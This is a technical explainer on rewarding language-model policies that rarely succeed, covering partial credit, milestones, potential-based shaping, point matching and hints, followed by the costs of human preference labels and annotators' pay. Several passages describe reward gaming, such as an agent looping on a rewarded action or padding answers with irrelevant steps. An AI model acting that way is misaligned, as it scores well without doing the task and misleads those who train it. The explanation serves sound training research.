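All of these methods depend on the policy succeeding at least occasionally. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that on the hardest set of visual Sudoku puzzles, 99.7 per cent of DAPO's groups of eight contained only wrong answers, and the rest contained both right and wrong ones. If the puzzles were equally difficult, that would correspond to a success rate of about 0.04 per cent, and DAPO would have to sample about 330 groups for each usable one.

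Larger groups did not solve the problem, as expected, since at that success rate about 98 per cent of groups would still be uniform with 64 rollouts each. A curriculum that adapted puzzle difficulty to the policy reduced the share of uniform groups to 54.7 per cent. It worked by giving the policy puzzles it could sometimes solve, which later made success on harder ones more likely.

As the success rate p approaches zero, the expected number of groups that must be sampled to get one usable group grows without limit. If only some prompts are impossible for the policy, DAPO fills its batches from the others and never trains on the impossible ones. If every prompt is impossible, the batch never fills. A filter can only choose among successes the policy already produces, so prompts with no successes need a different reward or help towards the solution.

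## Partial credit and partial solutions

A policy that never solves a task can still learn from it if developers reward progress towards the solution or start the policy partway through one. A problem from the 2025 AIME shows the difference. The goal is to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so at least one bracket must be zero. 3x + 2y is zero for 67 pairs and 4x − 3y for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

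A rollout that does all this but doesn't subtract the shared pair answers 118 and gets an outcome reward of 0, the same as a random wrong guess. Partial credit would reward it for the factorisation and the two counts. Alternatively, developers could put the factorisation in the prompt and keep the outcome reward. The policy would then only have to do the counting, which it might sometimes get right.

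Clay and colleagues used this problem to test partial credit. A language model gave outputs points for any of five parts of the solution. For their film quotation, they scored outputs by how few insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn them into the quotation. They concluded that a dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. But they designed each reward for a single task whose solution they knew. Training on thousands of tasks requires a way to produce such scores automatically.

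### Scores for each step

The most direct approach is a process reward, a score for each intermediate step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge each step of mathematics solutions and trained a reward model on their labels. They found this model more reliable than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. However, labellers have to follow the reasoning closely enough to find any errors, which takes far more work than checking an answer.

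*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the labellers with automatic continuations. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the known answer becomes the step's score. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed after one step and none succeed after the next, the later step probably contains a mistake. At 8 continuations per step, scoring a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

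Scoring a step by how often continuations from it succeed works poorly at the start of a long task. Almost no continuation succeeds from there, so good and bad steps both score zero. A stronger model could write the continuations, but developers may not have one that can finish the task.

A correct step may also be useless, so a policy could earn reward for every line by filling its answer with true but irrelevant algebra. Fu and colleagues tested a process reward on GSM-Infinite, which generates mathematics problems with an adjustable horizon. A Gemini model judged whether each quarter of the token budget contained sound reasoning. At a horizon of 8 steps, the policy trained with this reward solved 32.9 per cent of problems, compared with 68.4 per cent for the policy trained with an outcome reward. At 24 steps, the results were close, at 8.0 and 9.1 per cent. The judge assessed each quarter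 without the text before it, so a better process reward might have produced better results.

### Predicting eventual success

A learned critic removes the need for continuations by predicting how an unfinished attempt will turn out. PPO's value network is such a critic. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could tell better actions from worse ones in agent tasks. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, ran the task to the end several times from each one, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. For decisions far from the end, the ranking was little better than chance.

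SCALE adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability of eventual success. It credits each action according to how much this probability changes. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.30, moves to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10 after the first three actions, and becomes 0 when the fourth ends in failure. The changes are +0.20, −0.05, −0.35 and −0.10, so the third action receives the most negative credit.

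SCALE also counts later changes towards an action's credit, with weights that shrink with distance. If each weight is half the previous one, the first action gets

0.20 − 0.025 − 0.0875 − 0.0125 = +0.075

Plain GRPO never gives an action in a failed rollout a positive advantage. SCALE multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, then adds it to the usual PPO advantage. The weight is zero if the critic predicts outcomes no better than the batch's average success rate would.

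With Qwen3-8B, SCALE averaged 51.75 per cent on BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, compared with 36.25 for PPO. It scored 46.25 when only the credit from changes in predicted success was removed, so about two-thirds of the gain came from something else. Learning to predict success may have improved the critic in general. But the version without the success output should be close to ordinary PPO, and it still scored 43.25, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

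SCALE needs no reference solutions or judge. It can make better use of rare successes, but its critic, like PPO's value network, provides no useful credit if every rollout fails.

### Milestones in agent tasks

Many agent tasks have subgoals that a program can check. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent might have to find an object, pick it up, heat it and put it somewhere. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld with GRPO. Fewer than 27 per cent of rollouts completed the whole task, while between 39 and 47 per cent completed at least one subgoal but failed the task. GRPO gave these partial successes the same zero reward as rollouts that completed no subgoals.

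When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gets no learning signal from them. When some succeed, it discourages every step of the failed ones, including steps that completed a subgoal. The researchers describe failed rollouts as providing no learning signal, which is true only in the first case.

The BEACON method divides each rollout at its milestones, the points where the environment shows that the agent has completed a subgoal. The action that reaches a milestone gets a fixed reward, and each earlier action in the same segment gets 5 per cent less than the one after it. With a milestone reward of 1, the actions in a three-action segment earn 0.90, 0.95 and 1, an average of 0.95, while those in a six-action segment that reaches the same milestone average 0.88.

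BEACON then compares each action's reward with the average reward per action among rollouts that reached the same milestone, which favours quicker routes to it. A mistake after the milestone does not affect this comparison. BEACON adds the result to the standard GRPO advantage for the whole task, so the policy is still trained to finish the task.

BEACON solved 92.9 per cent of long ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent for GRPO. On short tasks, BEACON solved 96.8 per cent and GRPO 76.7 per cent. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments in which successes are much rarer, BEACON reached 45.3 per cent and GRPO 21.1 per cent. These are large gains, but all the environments in the study make subgoals easy to detect. A developer training a model to find an obscure software bug may not know the subgoals until someone has fixed the bug.

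Liu and colleagues report a slightly higher ALFWorld average for SCALE (93.4 per cent) than for BEACON (91.4 per cent) with the same model. But on chores with two objects, SCALE scored 82.6 per cent and BEACON 92.9 per cent. These appear to be the tasks that Wang and colleagues classed as long, because the baseline scores in the two papers match exactly. SCALE's higher average therefore does not show that it handles long tasks better.

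### How partial credit can mislead

Points for progress let an agent score well without finishing the task. If an agent earns a point each time it picks up a cup, it can earn more by repeatedly putting the cup down and picking it up again than by washing it. Even without such a loop, the agent may learn to do only an easy part of the task if attempting the rest puts those points at risk.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the choice of points matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on GSM8K. Their basic reward gave up to 5 points for correct formatting and 3 for the correct answer, and subtracted 1.5 for a wrong one. A perfectly formatted wrong answer therefore earned 3.5 of a possible 8 points. A wrong answer within 10 per cent of the correct number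 earned 5.9, although a close answer to a word problem is rarely a sign of sound reasoning.

The researchers had another language model, Kimi K2, write 50 additional reward functions, and tested each in a short training run. They scored the trained models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of all problems it gets right. The basic reward produced an F1 of 0.609. Adding the best combination of new rewards raised it to 0.795, but adding five picked at random lowered it to 0.047.

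These scores correspond to accuracies of about 44, 66 and 2 per cent if each wrong or missing answer counts as one error. The same assumption reproduces the reported accuracy of the best combination. The gain is probably inflated because the researchers selected rewards on the same test questions they used for the final scores. Selection can't explain the collapse, but they tried only one random combination, and it's impossible to tell from F1 alone whether the model reasoned badly or stopped giving answers in a readable format.

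### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), they gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that indicates how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an additional reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With γ = 1, the additional reward is the change in potential. An agent that picks up a cup gains a point and loses it when it puts the cup down, so repeating the two actions earns nothing.

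When the rewards from a whole rollout of T steps are added up, with the usual discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel and leave

total additional reward = γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(initial state)

If the potential is zero once the task has ended, the additional rewards in a rollout add up to −Φ(initial state). This sum is the same for every rollout from the same prompt, so it can't change which policy has the highest average score. A rollout that completes three subgoals and then fails gains one point for each subgoal and loses all three points at the end.

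That cancellation also limits what the additional reward can do in GRPO. If the algorithm gives every token the rollout's total reward, the additional reward adds the same constant to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A group of eight failed rollouts therefore still has advantages of zero, even if some made more progress than others.

Crediting each action with all the rewards that follow it doesn't solve this. In a failed rollout with γ = 1, the additional rewards from state s on sum to −Φ(s), whichever action the policy takes there. The potential is therefore only a baseline, and the average update for a policy that never succeeds is still zero.

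Shaping can help if the algorithm gives more weight to nearby rewards, as SCALE does. SCALE rewards changes in the predicted probability of success, which is in effect potential-based shaping with that probability as the potential. A good action receives credit before a later mistake cancels it. If a policy always fails, however, some credit for progress has to remain after the failure, which means giving up the simple guarantee of potential-based shaping.

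### Progressive point matching

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, keeps that credit. A language model divides one reference solution per problem into reasoning points, which are intermediate results that later steps can use without repeating their derivation. One GSM-Infinite problem asks for the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest. Its points are that (1) Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles, (2) Beverly Forest has 4 more than that, or 8, (3) this makes 8 adult animals in all, and (4) the final answer is 8.

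The training system splits each rollout into segments. At the end of each segment, a judge reads everything the policy has written so far and counts how many reference points it has reached. The segment's reward is the increase in the count:

reward for segment k = points reached by the end of segment k − points reached by the end of segment k − 1

Suppose there are ten points and four segments. A successful rollout with counts of 3, 3, 7 and 10 gets rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 3. A failed rollout with counts of 3, 5, 5 and 5 gets 3, 2, 0 and 0. The intermediate counts cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so each rollout's total is its final count. But the failed rollout keeps its 5 points, and the rewards show where its progress stopped.

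A policy might also solve the problem by a route that misses some of the points. To avoid penalising this, the method uses a graph of which points depend on which others. Reaching a later point earns credit for the earlier ones that lead to it. Reaching the correct answer earns credit for all of them, so rollouts that reach it always get the maximum score, whatever their route. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy can solve the problem every time.

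The proof covers only the best policies, but training mostly compares imperfect ones. For example, one policy might always earn 8 of the 10 points but never solve the problem, while another solves it 70 per cent of the time and earns only 2 points otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The first policy scores higher even though it never succeeds. Adding an outcome reward can correct this. With another 10 points for success, the second policy would average 14.6 and the first would stay at 8.

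The proof assumes that a correct answer always earns full credit. In the implementation, a language model draws the graph under instructions not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant, which helps prevent a lucky guess from earning full credit. The proof therefore doesn't apply to these graphs unless the training code separately gives full credit for correct answers.

Fu and colleagues tested several other rewards on GSM-Infinite, using the same model and amount of training as for the outcome reward. One of these, Verifree, rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable under the model.

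| Training reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Verifree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Point matching, one total per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At 24 steps, the segment rewards led to roughly double the success rate of the outcome reward. At 8 steps, they did slightly worse than the outcome reward, presumably because successes were common enough to learn from without them. The version that gave every token the rollout's total reward did much better than the outcome reward at 16 steps but no better at 24, so on the longest problems it evidently mattered which part of the rollout received the credit.

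The gain at 24 steps also depended on other parts of the method. Without an added outcome reward, the success rate was only 6.3 per cent, barely above its starting level. It was 7.1 per cent when the researchers divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, possibly because the division magnified the judge's errors. The comparison with ordinary GRPO therefore shows that the whole method works better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the points.

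The results were mixed on competition mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on problems from the Polaris collection, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer, and allowed 16,384 in the tests. On the 2025 AIME, point matching reached a pass@1 of 53.5 per cent, compared with 56.0 for GRPO and 51.0 before training. The AIME has 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gap between the two methods amounts to less than one problem. Point matching had the higher pass@8, at 74.8 per cent compared with 72.7 for GRPO. On the 2025 HMMT, another school competition, it led GRPO by 2.5 points at pass@1 and 4.2 at pass@8. The untrained model could already solve about half of the AIME problems, so the AIME was a poor test of a method designed for tasks the policy almost never solves.

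### Starting from part of a solution

Giving the policy part of the solution shortens the task, so the outcome reward can become informative without any partial credit. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the policy gets each step right half the time and succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prompt contains the first 15 steps, the policy has five left and succeeds about once in 32 attempts. Once practice has made it 95 per cent reliable on each of those five, developers can give it only the first ten steps. It then has five unpractised steps and five practised ones to complete, and succeeds about once in 41 attempts. Repeating this process lets the policy learn the whole task without waiting for a one-in-a-million success.

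Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which Qu and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a simpler version. The prompt contains the opening of a reference solution and an instruction to continue without restating it. The policy writes the rest, and the usual verifier checks the answer. Other prompts in the same batch have no opening, because the policy must eventually work without one. Learning the later steps can help the policy on those prompts whenever it reaches a similar intermediate result by itself.

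Fu and colleagues compared POPE with point matching on 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They trained the model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where its measured success rate was zero, and tested it with a limit of 16,384.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 0.4% | 2.3% |
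| Process reward | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Progressive point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

GRPO made no progress, while the openings in POPE tripled the tiny success rate and point matching raised it almost ninefold. With point matching, about 95 per cent of rollouts contributed to training, compared with about 0.2 per cent with the outcome reward. When the researchers gave credit only for reaching the points in the same order as the reference solution, pass@1 fell to 0.04 per cent, which was worse than with no training.

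The comparison may underestimate POPE. The researchers chose these problems because the model could sometimes solve them after reading ten paragraphs of the reference solution, but their POPE run provided only one. A longer opening would have made successes more common during training but would have given the policy less practice with the early steps.

Point matching trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens also achieved a higher pass@8 than the same method trained with 8,192 (14.8 per cent against 12.5 per cent), though its pass@1 was slightly lower. The researchers found that the policy with the larger limit had learned to guess early and stop. The policy with the smaller limit had almost no chance of finishing during training, so nearly all its reward came from making progress. Collecting points without finishing helped in this case because the test allowed enough tokens to complete the work.

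### Hints that fade

A policy trained only with hints may come to depend on them. Fu therefore reduced their use during training on the hard visual mathematics problems, which Qwen2-VL-2B had solved at most once in eight attempts. At the start, 95 per cent of rollouts began with part of a reference solution. The share fell to 5 per cent over 300 steps, and the last 200 steps used no hints.

A preliminary test showed why hints might help. Giving the model half of a reference solution raised its success rate from 7.2 to 34.4 per cent. If all problems were equally hard, that increase would reduce the share of groups in which all four attempts succeed or all four fail from about 74 to about 20 per cent.

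Fu compared eleven training methods on the same problems, with the same number of steps and prompts. The table shows seven. The first column of scores is for 800 similar problems kept out of training, and the second is for DynaMath, a separate visual mathematics benchmark on which the untrained model scored 25.8 per cent.

| Method | Held-out hard problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 27.5% |
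| GRPO with fading hints | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| PPO, critic trained by regression | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| PPO, critic trained by classification | 53.6% | 31.9% |
| Teacher's scores only | 40.5% | 29.1% |
| GRPO and teacher's scores, fading | 49.6% | 30.6% |
| GRPO and teacher's scores on failures only | 40.8% | 29.1% |

The fading hints added about 10 points on the hard problems. In an earlier round, Fu had found no benefit from hints on easier problems, where the share of groups with only wrong answers started at 77 per cent and soon fell to about 30. In the later round, that share started between 85 and 97 per cent. Hints seem to help mainly when plain GRPO has too few successes to get started.

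The best score on the hard problems came from PPO with a critic trained by classification. The two PPO runs differed only in how the critic learned to predict the reward. Regression trains it to output a single number, while classification divides the range of possible rewards into 101 intervals and trains it to assign a probability to each. Switching from regression to classification added 14.4 points. The regression critic started with very inaccurate predictions, so its poor result is weak evidence about critics in general.

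Fu trained each method only once. In earlier experiments, scores from repeated GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and Fu advises against ranking methods that differ by less than about 5. On the hard problems, the gains from hints and the better critic are larger than that, but the differences on DynaMath are not. Fu points out that the six best methods on DynaMath were also the six best on the hard problems. This makes it less likely that the gains are specific to one set of problems, but one run per method is still weak evidence.

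Combining hints with a teacher's scores produced 49.4 per cent on the hard problems, no better than using either alone. Fu argues that both help the policy past the early stage when almost every group fails, so a policy that already has one gains little from the other.

### Training on demonstrations first

Developers can also train the policy on complete solutions before reinforcement learning starts, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from the outcome reward. In Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation, a model that initially produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time made little progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. Training on the quotation beforehand removed this obstacle, although the training data contained the exact answer that earned the reward.

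Training a model only on demonstrations can harm it. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a Gemini model's reference solutions to the Polaris problems. The model got better at the training problems, where its pass@8 rose from 29 to 61 per cent, but worse at new ones, with its pass@1 on the 2025 AIME falling from 51 to 10 per cent. The solutions were finished write-ups without the exploratory reasoning behind them, and the researchers trained the model in a mode that omits such reasoning, which probably contributed to the drop. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, a model trained only on ideal action sequences succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for BEACON.

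Imitation trains the policy only on states that lie on a correct path. If the policy makes an error, it may reach a state that no demonstration covered. Reinforcement learning then lets it practice continuing from its own mistakes, and the outcome reward does not require it to copy the reference wording.

### A teacher's score for every token

Distillation can provide the same practice if the teacher scores text that the policy has written. For each token in a rollout, the training system compares the probability that the teacher gives it with the probability that the policy gives it:

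advantage of the token = log(teacher's probability) − log(policy's probability)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log(3), or about +1.1. If the policy gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the advantage is about −3.9. So even a group of eight failures contributes to the update. But the scores measure agreement with the teacher, which isn't always the same as progress on the task.

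In Fu's comparison, a policy trained only on a larger model's scores did no better than GRPO on the hard problems. Fu's explanation is that the larger model, as teacher, limits how well the policy can do, and this teacher solved only 27.9 per cent of the problem collection. That doesn't fit the figures well, because the policy scored 40.5 per cent on held-out problems from the same collection. The policy may have scored higher because the two models were prompted or scored differently, or because it learned a useful answering style from the teacher without learning to imitate it exactly.

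When Fu combined the teacher's scores with the outcome reward, the scores added 8.6 points to GRPO if they applied to every rollout and gradually faded out, but made no difference if they applied only to failed rollouts and never faded. This is consistent with using the teacher to start learning and then relying on the outcome reward. However, the two runs also differed in which rollouts had scores, so fading alone may not explain the result.

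In on-policy self-distillation, the policy acts as its own teacher. One copy of the model has the reference solution in its prompt and scores the tokens generated by another copy that doesn't, so training doesn't require a stronger model. The method did poorly in Fu and colleagues' GSM-Infinite runs, with success rates of 28.3 per cent at 8 steps and 7.8 per cent at 24. A possible explanation is that the copy with the solution gives low probabilities to exploratory steps that the copy without it needs.

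### Where the additional information comes from

When a policy never succeeds, all of these methods need information beyond its failed rollouts and a final-answer check. This information can come from a reference solution, a judge, a stronger model or an environment that reports subgoals. Reference solutions are hardest to get for the problems where the policy needs them most. Fu and colleagues had a stronger model write a solution and its reasoning points for each of 3,509 usable problems from the Polaris data. They then removed problems where the solution disagreed with the known answer or the output had formatting errors, which left 2,287.

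Even the opening of a correct solution may not be enough for the model to solve a problem. The POPE comparison used 382 of 601 problems that the model had never solved. On the other 219, the model failed all 16 attempts even after reading ten paragraphs of a reference solution. A longer opening might work for such problems, but the more of the solution the prompt contains, the less of the task the policy practises.

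A judge is easier to obtain when a reference solution exists, because it only has to recognise results that the solution already contains. Fu and colleagues used a small, cheap Gemini model as the judge. To test its judgements, they gave the policy increasingly long parts of reference solutions and checked whether the points the policy reached rose with its success rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.856 with their final instructions and 0.768 with standard grading instructions. The judge and the solutions were the same in both cases, so the wording of the instructions affected how well the points tracked real progress.

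## What a human preference label costs

Developers depend on preference labels when a task has neither a reference solution nor a subgoal that a program can check. For each label, a person has to read two answers and choose between them, and the developer pays for that time.

### The parts of the price

Developers often buy labels through a supplier that recruits and manages the annotators. The price is then roughly

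price per usable label = t × w × n × (1 + c) / ((1 − m) × u)

Here t is the number of hours one judgement takes, and w is the annotator's hourly pay. The number of people who judge each pair is n, and buyers often pay for more than one to reduce random error. Training annotators and checking their work add a fraction c to the pay. The supplier keeps a share m of the price, and u is the share of delivered labels that the buyer can use.

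Labeling time depends mostly on the length of the comparison. At an assumed 240 words a minute, an annotator reads a 300-word comparison in 75 seconds and a 3,000-word one in 12.5 minutes, before checking any facts or running any code.

Pay for training AI ranges from $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and from $75 to $200 for licensed specialists, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits people to produce training data, compiled these ranges from job sites.

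Mercor's finances also give a rough idea of the supplier's share. The company says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report from August reprinted by The Star. That is about $1.5 billion a year. bianet's *Humans in the machine* puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue in June at roughly $2 billion, which would leave the company about 27 per cent of revenue.

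*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February, gave earlier figures of over $1 million a day in pay and over $500 million a year in revenue, which leaves the supplier the same share, roughly a quarter. But bianet gives annualized revenue of $760 million for that month, which would leave the supplier about half. The supplier also has to cover recruitment, software and staff from its share, so not all of it is profit.

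### Two worked cases

In the first case, three general annotators each spend three minutes on a 300-word comparison, including time to weigh the answers and record a choice. In the second, one specialist, such as a doctor checking two treatment plans, spends half an hour on a comparison. In both cases, training and checking add 20 per cent to pay, the supplier keeps 25 per cent of the price, and the buyer discards 10 per cent of the labels. These three percentages are illustrative.

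| | General annotator | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $150 |
| Pay per judgement | $1.00 | $75 |
| Pay per pair | $3.00 (three people) | $75 (one person) |
| With training and checking | $3.60 | $90 |
| With the supplier's share | $4.80 | $120 |
| Per usable label | $5.33 | $133 |

With only one annotator per pair, the short comparison would cost $1.78. A single specialist judgement therefore costs 75 times as much as a general one. The longer task accounts for a factor of 10 and the higher pay for a factor of 7.5.

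At these prices, 100,000 usable labels would cost $533,000 from general annotators and $13.3 million from specialists. The specialists would need at least 50,000 hours, so finishing in six weeks would take more than 200 of them working full-time.

### Delay and waste

Preference labels lose value while the developer waits for them. In *Preference Data*, Lambert explains that labels work best when they compare answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. If the developer changes the model before the labels arrive, they will compare answers that the model may no longer give.

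Lambert gives the example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches of labels for six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the batches were the same size and the first two were unusable, each remaining label would cost 50 per cent more than the contract price per label.

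Postponing the work is difficult too, because suppliers schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. A team whose model isn't ready may have to keep collecting labels for outputs it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model. He also reports that some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

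### Published comparisons with AI labels

The best-known cost comparison is by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They estimated the cost of human labels from the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words in 2023. Their average task, a document and two candidate summaries, had 304 words, so each label would cost $0.67.

The cost estimate for AI labels used GPT-4's price, although the labels in the experiments came from Google's PaLM 2. Each comparison had 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the model judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The total was just under $0.06 per pair.

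Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the difference between specialists and general workers, and the cost of setting up AI labelling. Their price for a human label looks low even for simple work. Under the assumptions in the first worked case, $0.67 pays for about 68 seconds of one annotator's time, but reading 304 words at 240 words a minute takes 76 seconds.

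*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports a cost of 6.3 yuan (about $0.90) per pair for judgements by three annotators, or about $0.30 per judgement. Using GPT-3.5 to compare nine answers to a prompt cost 0.32 yuan. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so an AI label cost about 0.009 yuan per pair, roughly 1/700 of the human price.

Li and colleagues also estimate that having humans label all 36 pairs would cost about 150 yuan, but 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each would cost 227 yuan, and they don't explain the difference. At the 6.3-yuan rate, human labels for all 18,500 prompts in their main training set would have cost about 4.2 million yuan, compared with about 5,900 yuan for AI labels.

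In his book on RLHF, Lambert puts a human label at $1 to over $10 and an AI label at under $0.01.

| Source | Human label | AI label | What the human price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | One reading of 304 words at a list price |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | about $0.90 | about $0.001 | Three annotators in one project |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | A general range |

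The human prices differ partly because the tasks differ. Comparing two short summaries takes much less time and knowledge than comparing two long answers about tax law. Local wages probably matter too, since Li and colleagues paid less than half as much per judgement as Lee and colleagues. The AI prices differ mainly because GPT-3.5 was much cheaper than GPT-4.

At Lambert's prices, 100,000 human labels cost between $100,000 and more than $1 million, while 100,000 AI labels cost less than $1,000. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the same number of labels costs $67,000 from humans and $6,000 from an AI. Human labels therefore cost from about 11 to more than 1,000 times as much, but AI labels are worth using only if they are accurate enough for the task.

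Prices per pair can also be misleading when annotators rank several answers at once. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs without requiring 36 separate comparisons. If the ranking takes 20 minutes at $20 an hour, the annotator's pay is about $0.19 per pair. But the pairs contain overlapping information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking provides at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could provide 36 bits.

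### How many labels developers have bought

If labelers had ranked four outputs for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have produced 198,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues used an earlier OpenAI dataset of judgements on summaries, which has 92,000 comparisons, and two parts of the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022, each with over 40,000 training comparisons.

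Meta collected far more for Llama 2 in 2023, about a million comparisons. In *The Economics of Alignment*, the blogger jmamath estimates that a million pairs would cost between $300,000 and $670,000. The upper figure uses Lee and colleagues' price, so it has the same omissions and doesn't independently support that price. At Lambert's prices, a million labels would cost between $1 million and more than $10 million.

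Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent public datasets of human preferences. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading companies' collections have grown or shrunk since Llama 2.

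### From general annotators to specialists

Suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI used thousands of workers to write and rate the answers that trained early chatbots. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that models trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer could check the results. For other professions, AI companies therefore began paying specialists to define and judge good work.

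Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Gold that his company hires mostly in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law. One of its contractors, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions from her practice, worded as a patient or doctor might ask them, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

Much of this work is writing difficult prompts, model answers and grading criteria rather than labelling preferences. Specialists' hourly pay is still a fair guide to the price of their labels, but the suppliers' total revenue includes the other work, so it is a poor guide to how much developers spend on labels.

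Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report republished in January, lists hourly pay from $45 for a video editor to $250 for a dermatologist. Poets could earn as much as $150. According to Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and puts its overall average at $111. Mercor's compilation of job-site data gives an industry average of $31.

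Advertised rates are a poor guide to income because the hours are uncertain. The Star reports that 30,000 contractors share Mercor's $4 million a day. That is about $930 each per week, or a little over eight hours' work at the average rate. Dagens PS cites workers' LinkedIn posts describing pay as low as €3 an hour.

Foody claims that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in making demand look strong, but Lambert also describes suppliers as short of people. Even so, some contractors can't find enough work. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks, after her project's workforce tripled. She spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen, hoping for a new task.

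Both accounts can be true, since a supplier may have too few cardiologists for one project and too many writers for another. It also has a reason to sign up more people than it needs, because a queue of waiting workers lets it start a task immediately. Waiting lowers the workers' effective pay. Someone who earns $45 an hour but waits one unpaid hour for every hour worked averages $22.50 an hour.

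Projects can also end without warning. A former journalist, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, installed monitoring software and joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. Work stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled the project a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Victoria's client cut the time allowed for each task, and contractors weren't paid for tasks that ran over.

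These are a few anonymous accounts, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to journalists, but lawsuits suggest that the problems are more widespread. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over contractors' employment status, unpaid waiting, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft and of misclassifying workers as contractors.

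### Labels and computing costs

The largest companies appear to spend much less on human labels than on compute, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites a one-year forecast of $500 million for training data. If both figures refer to the same year, data would cost about 1.6 per cent as much as training, and preference labels would be only part of that.

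Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They cite Scale AI's revenue, which was about $870 million in 2024 and which the company expected to reach $2 billion in 2025. But several developers buy from Scale AI, and even $2 billion is a sixteenth of OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026. Zhu and Kang could still be right about the final training run of a single model, because a company's budget also pays for experiments and other models.

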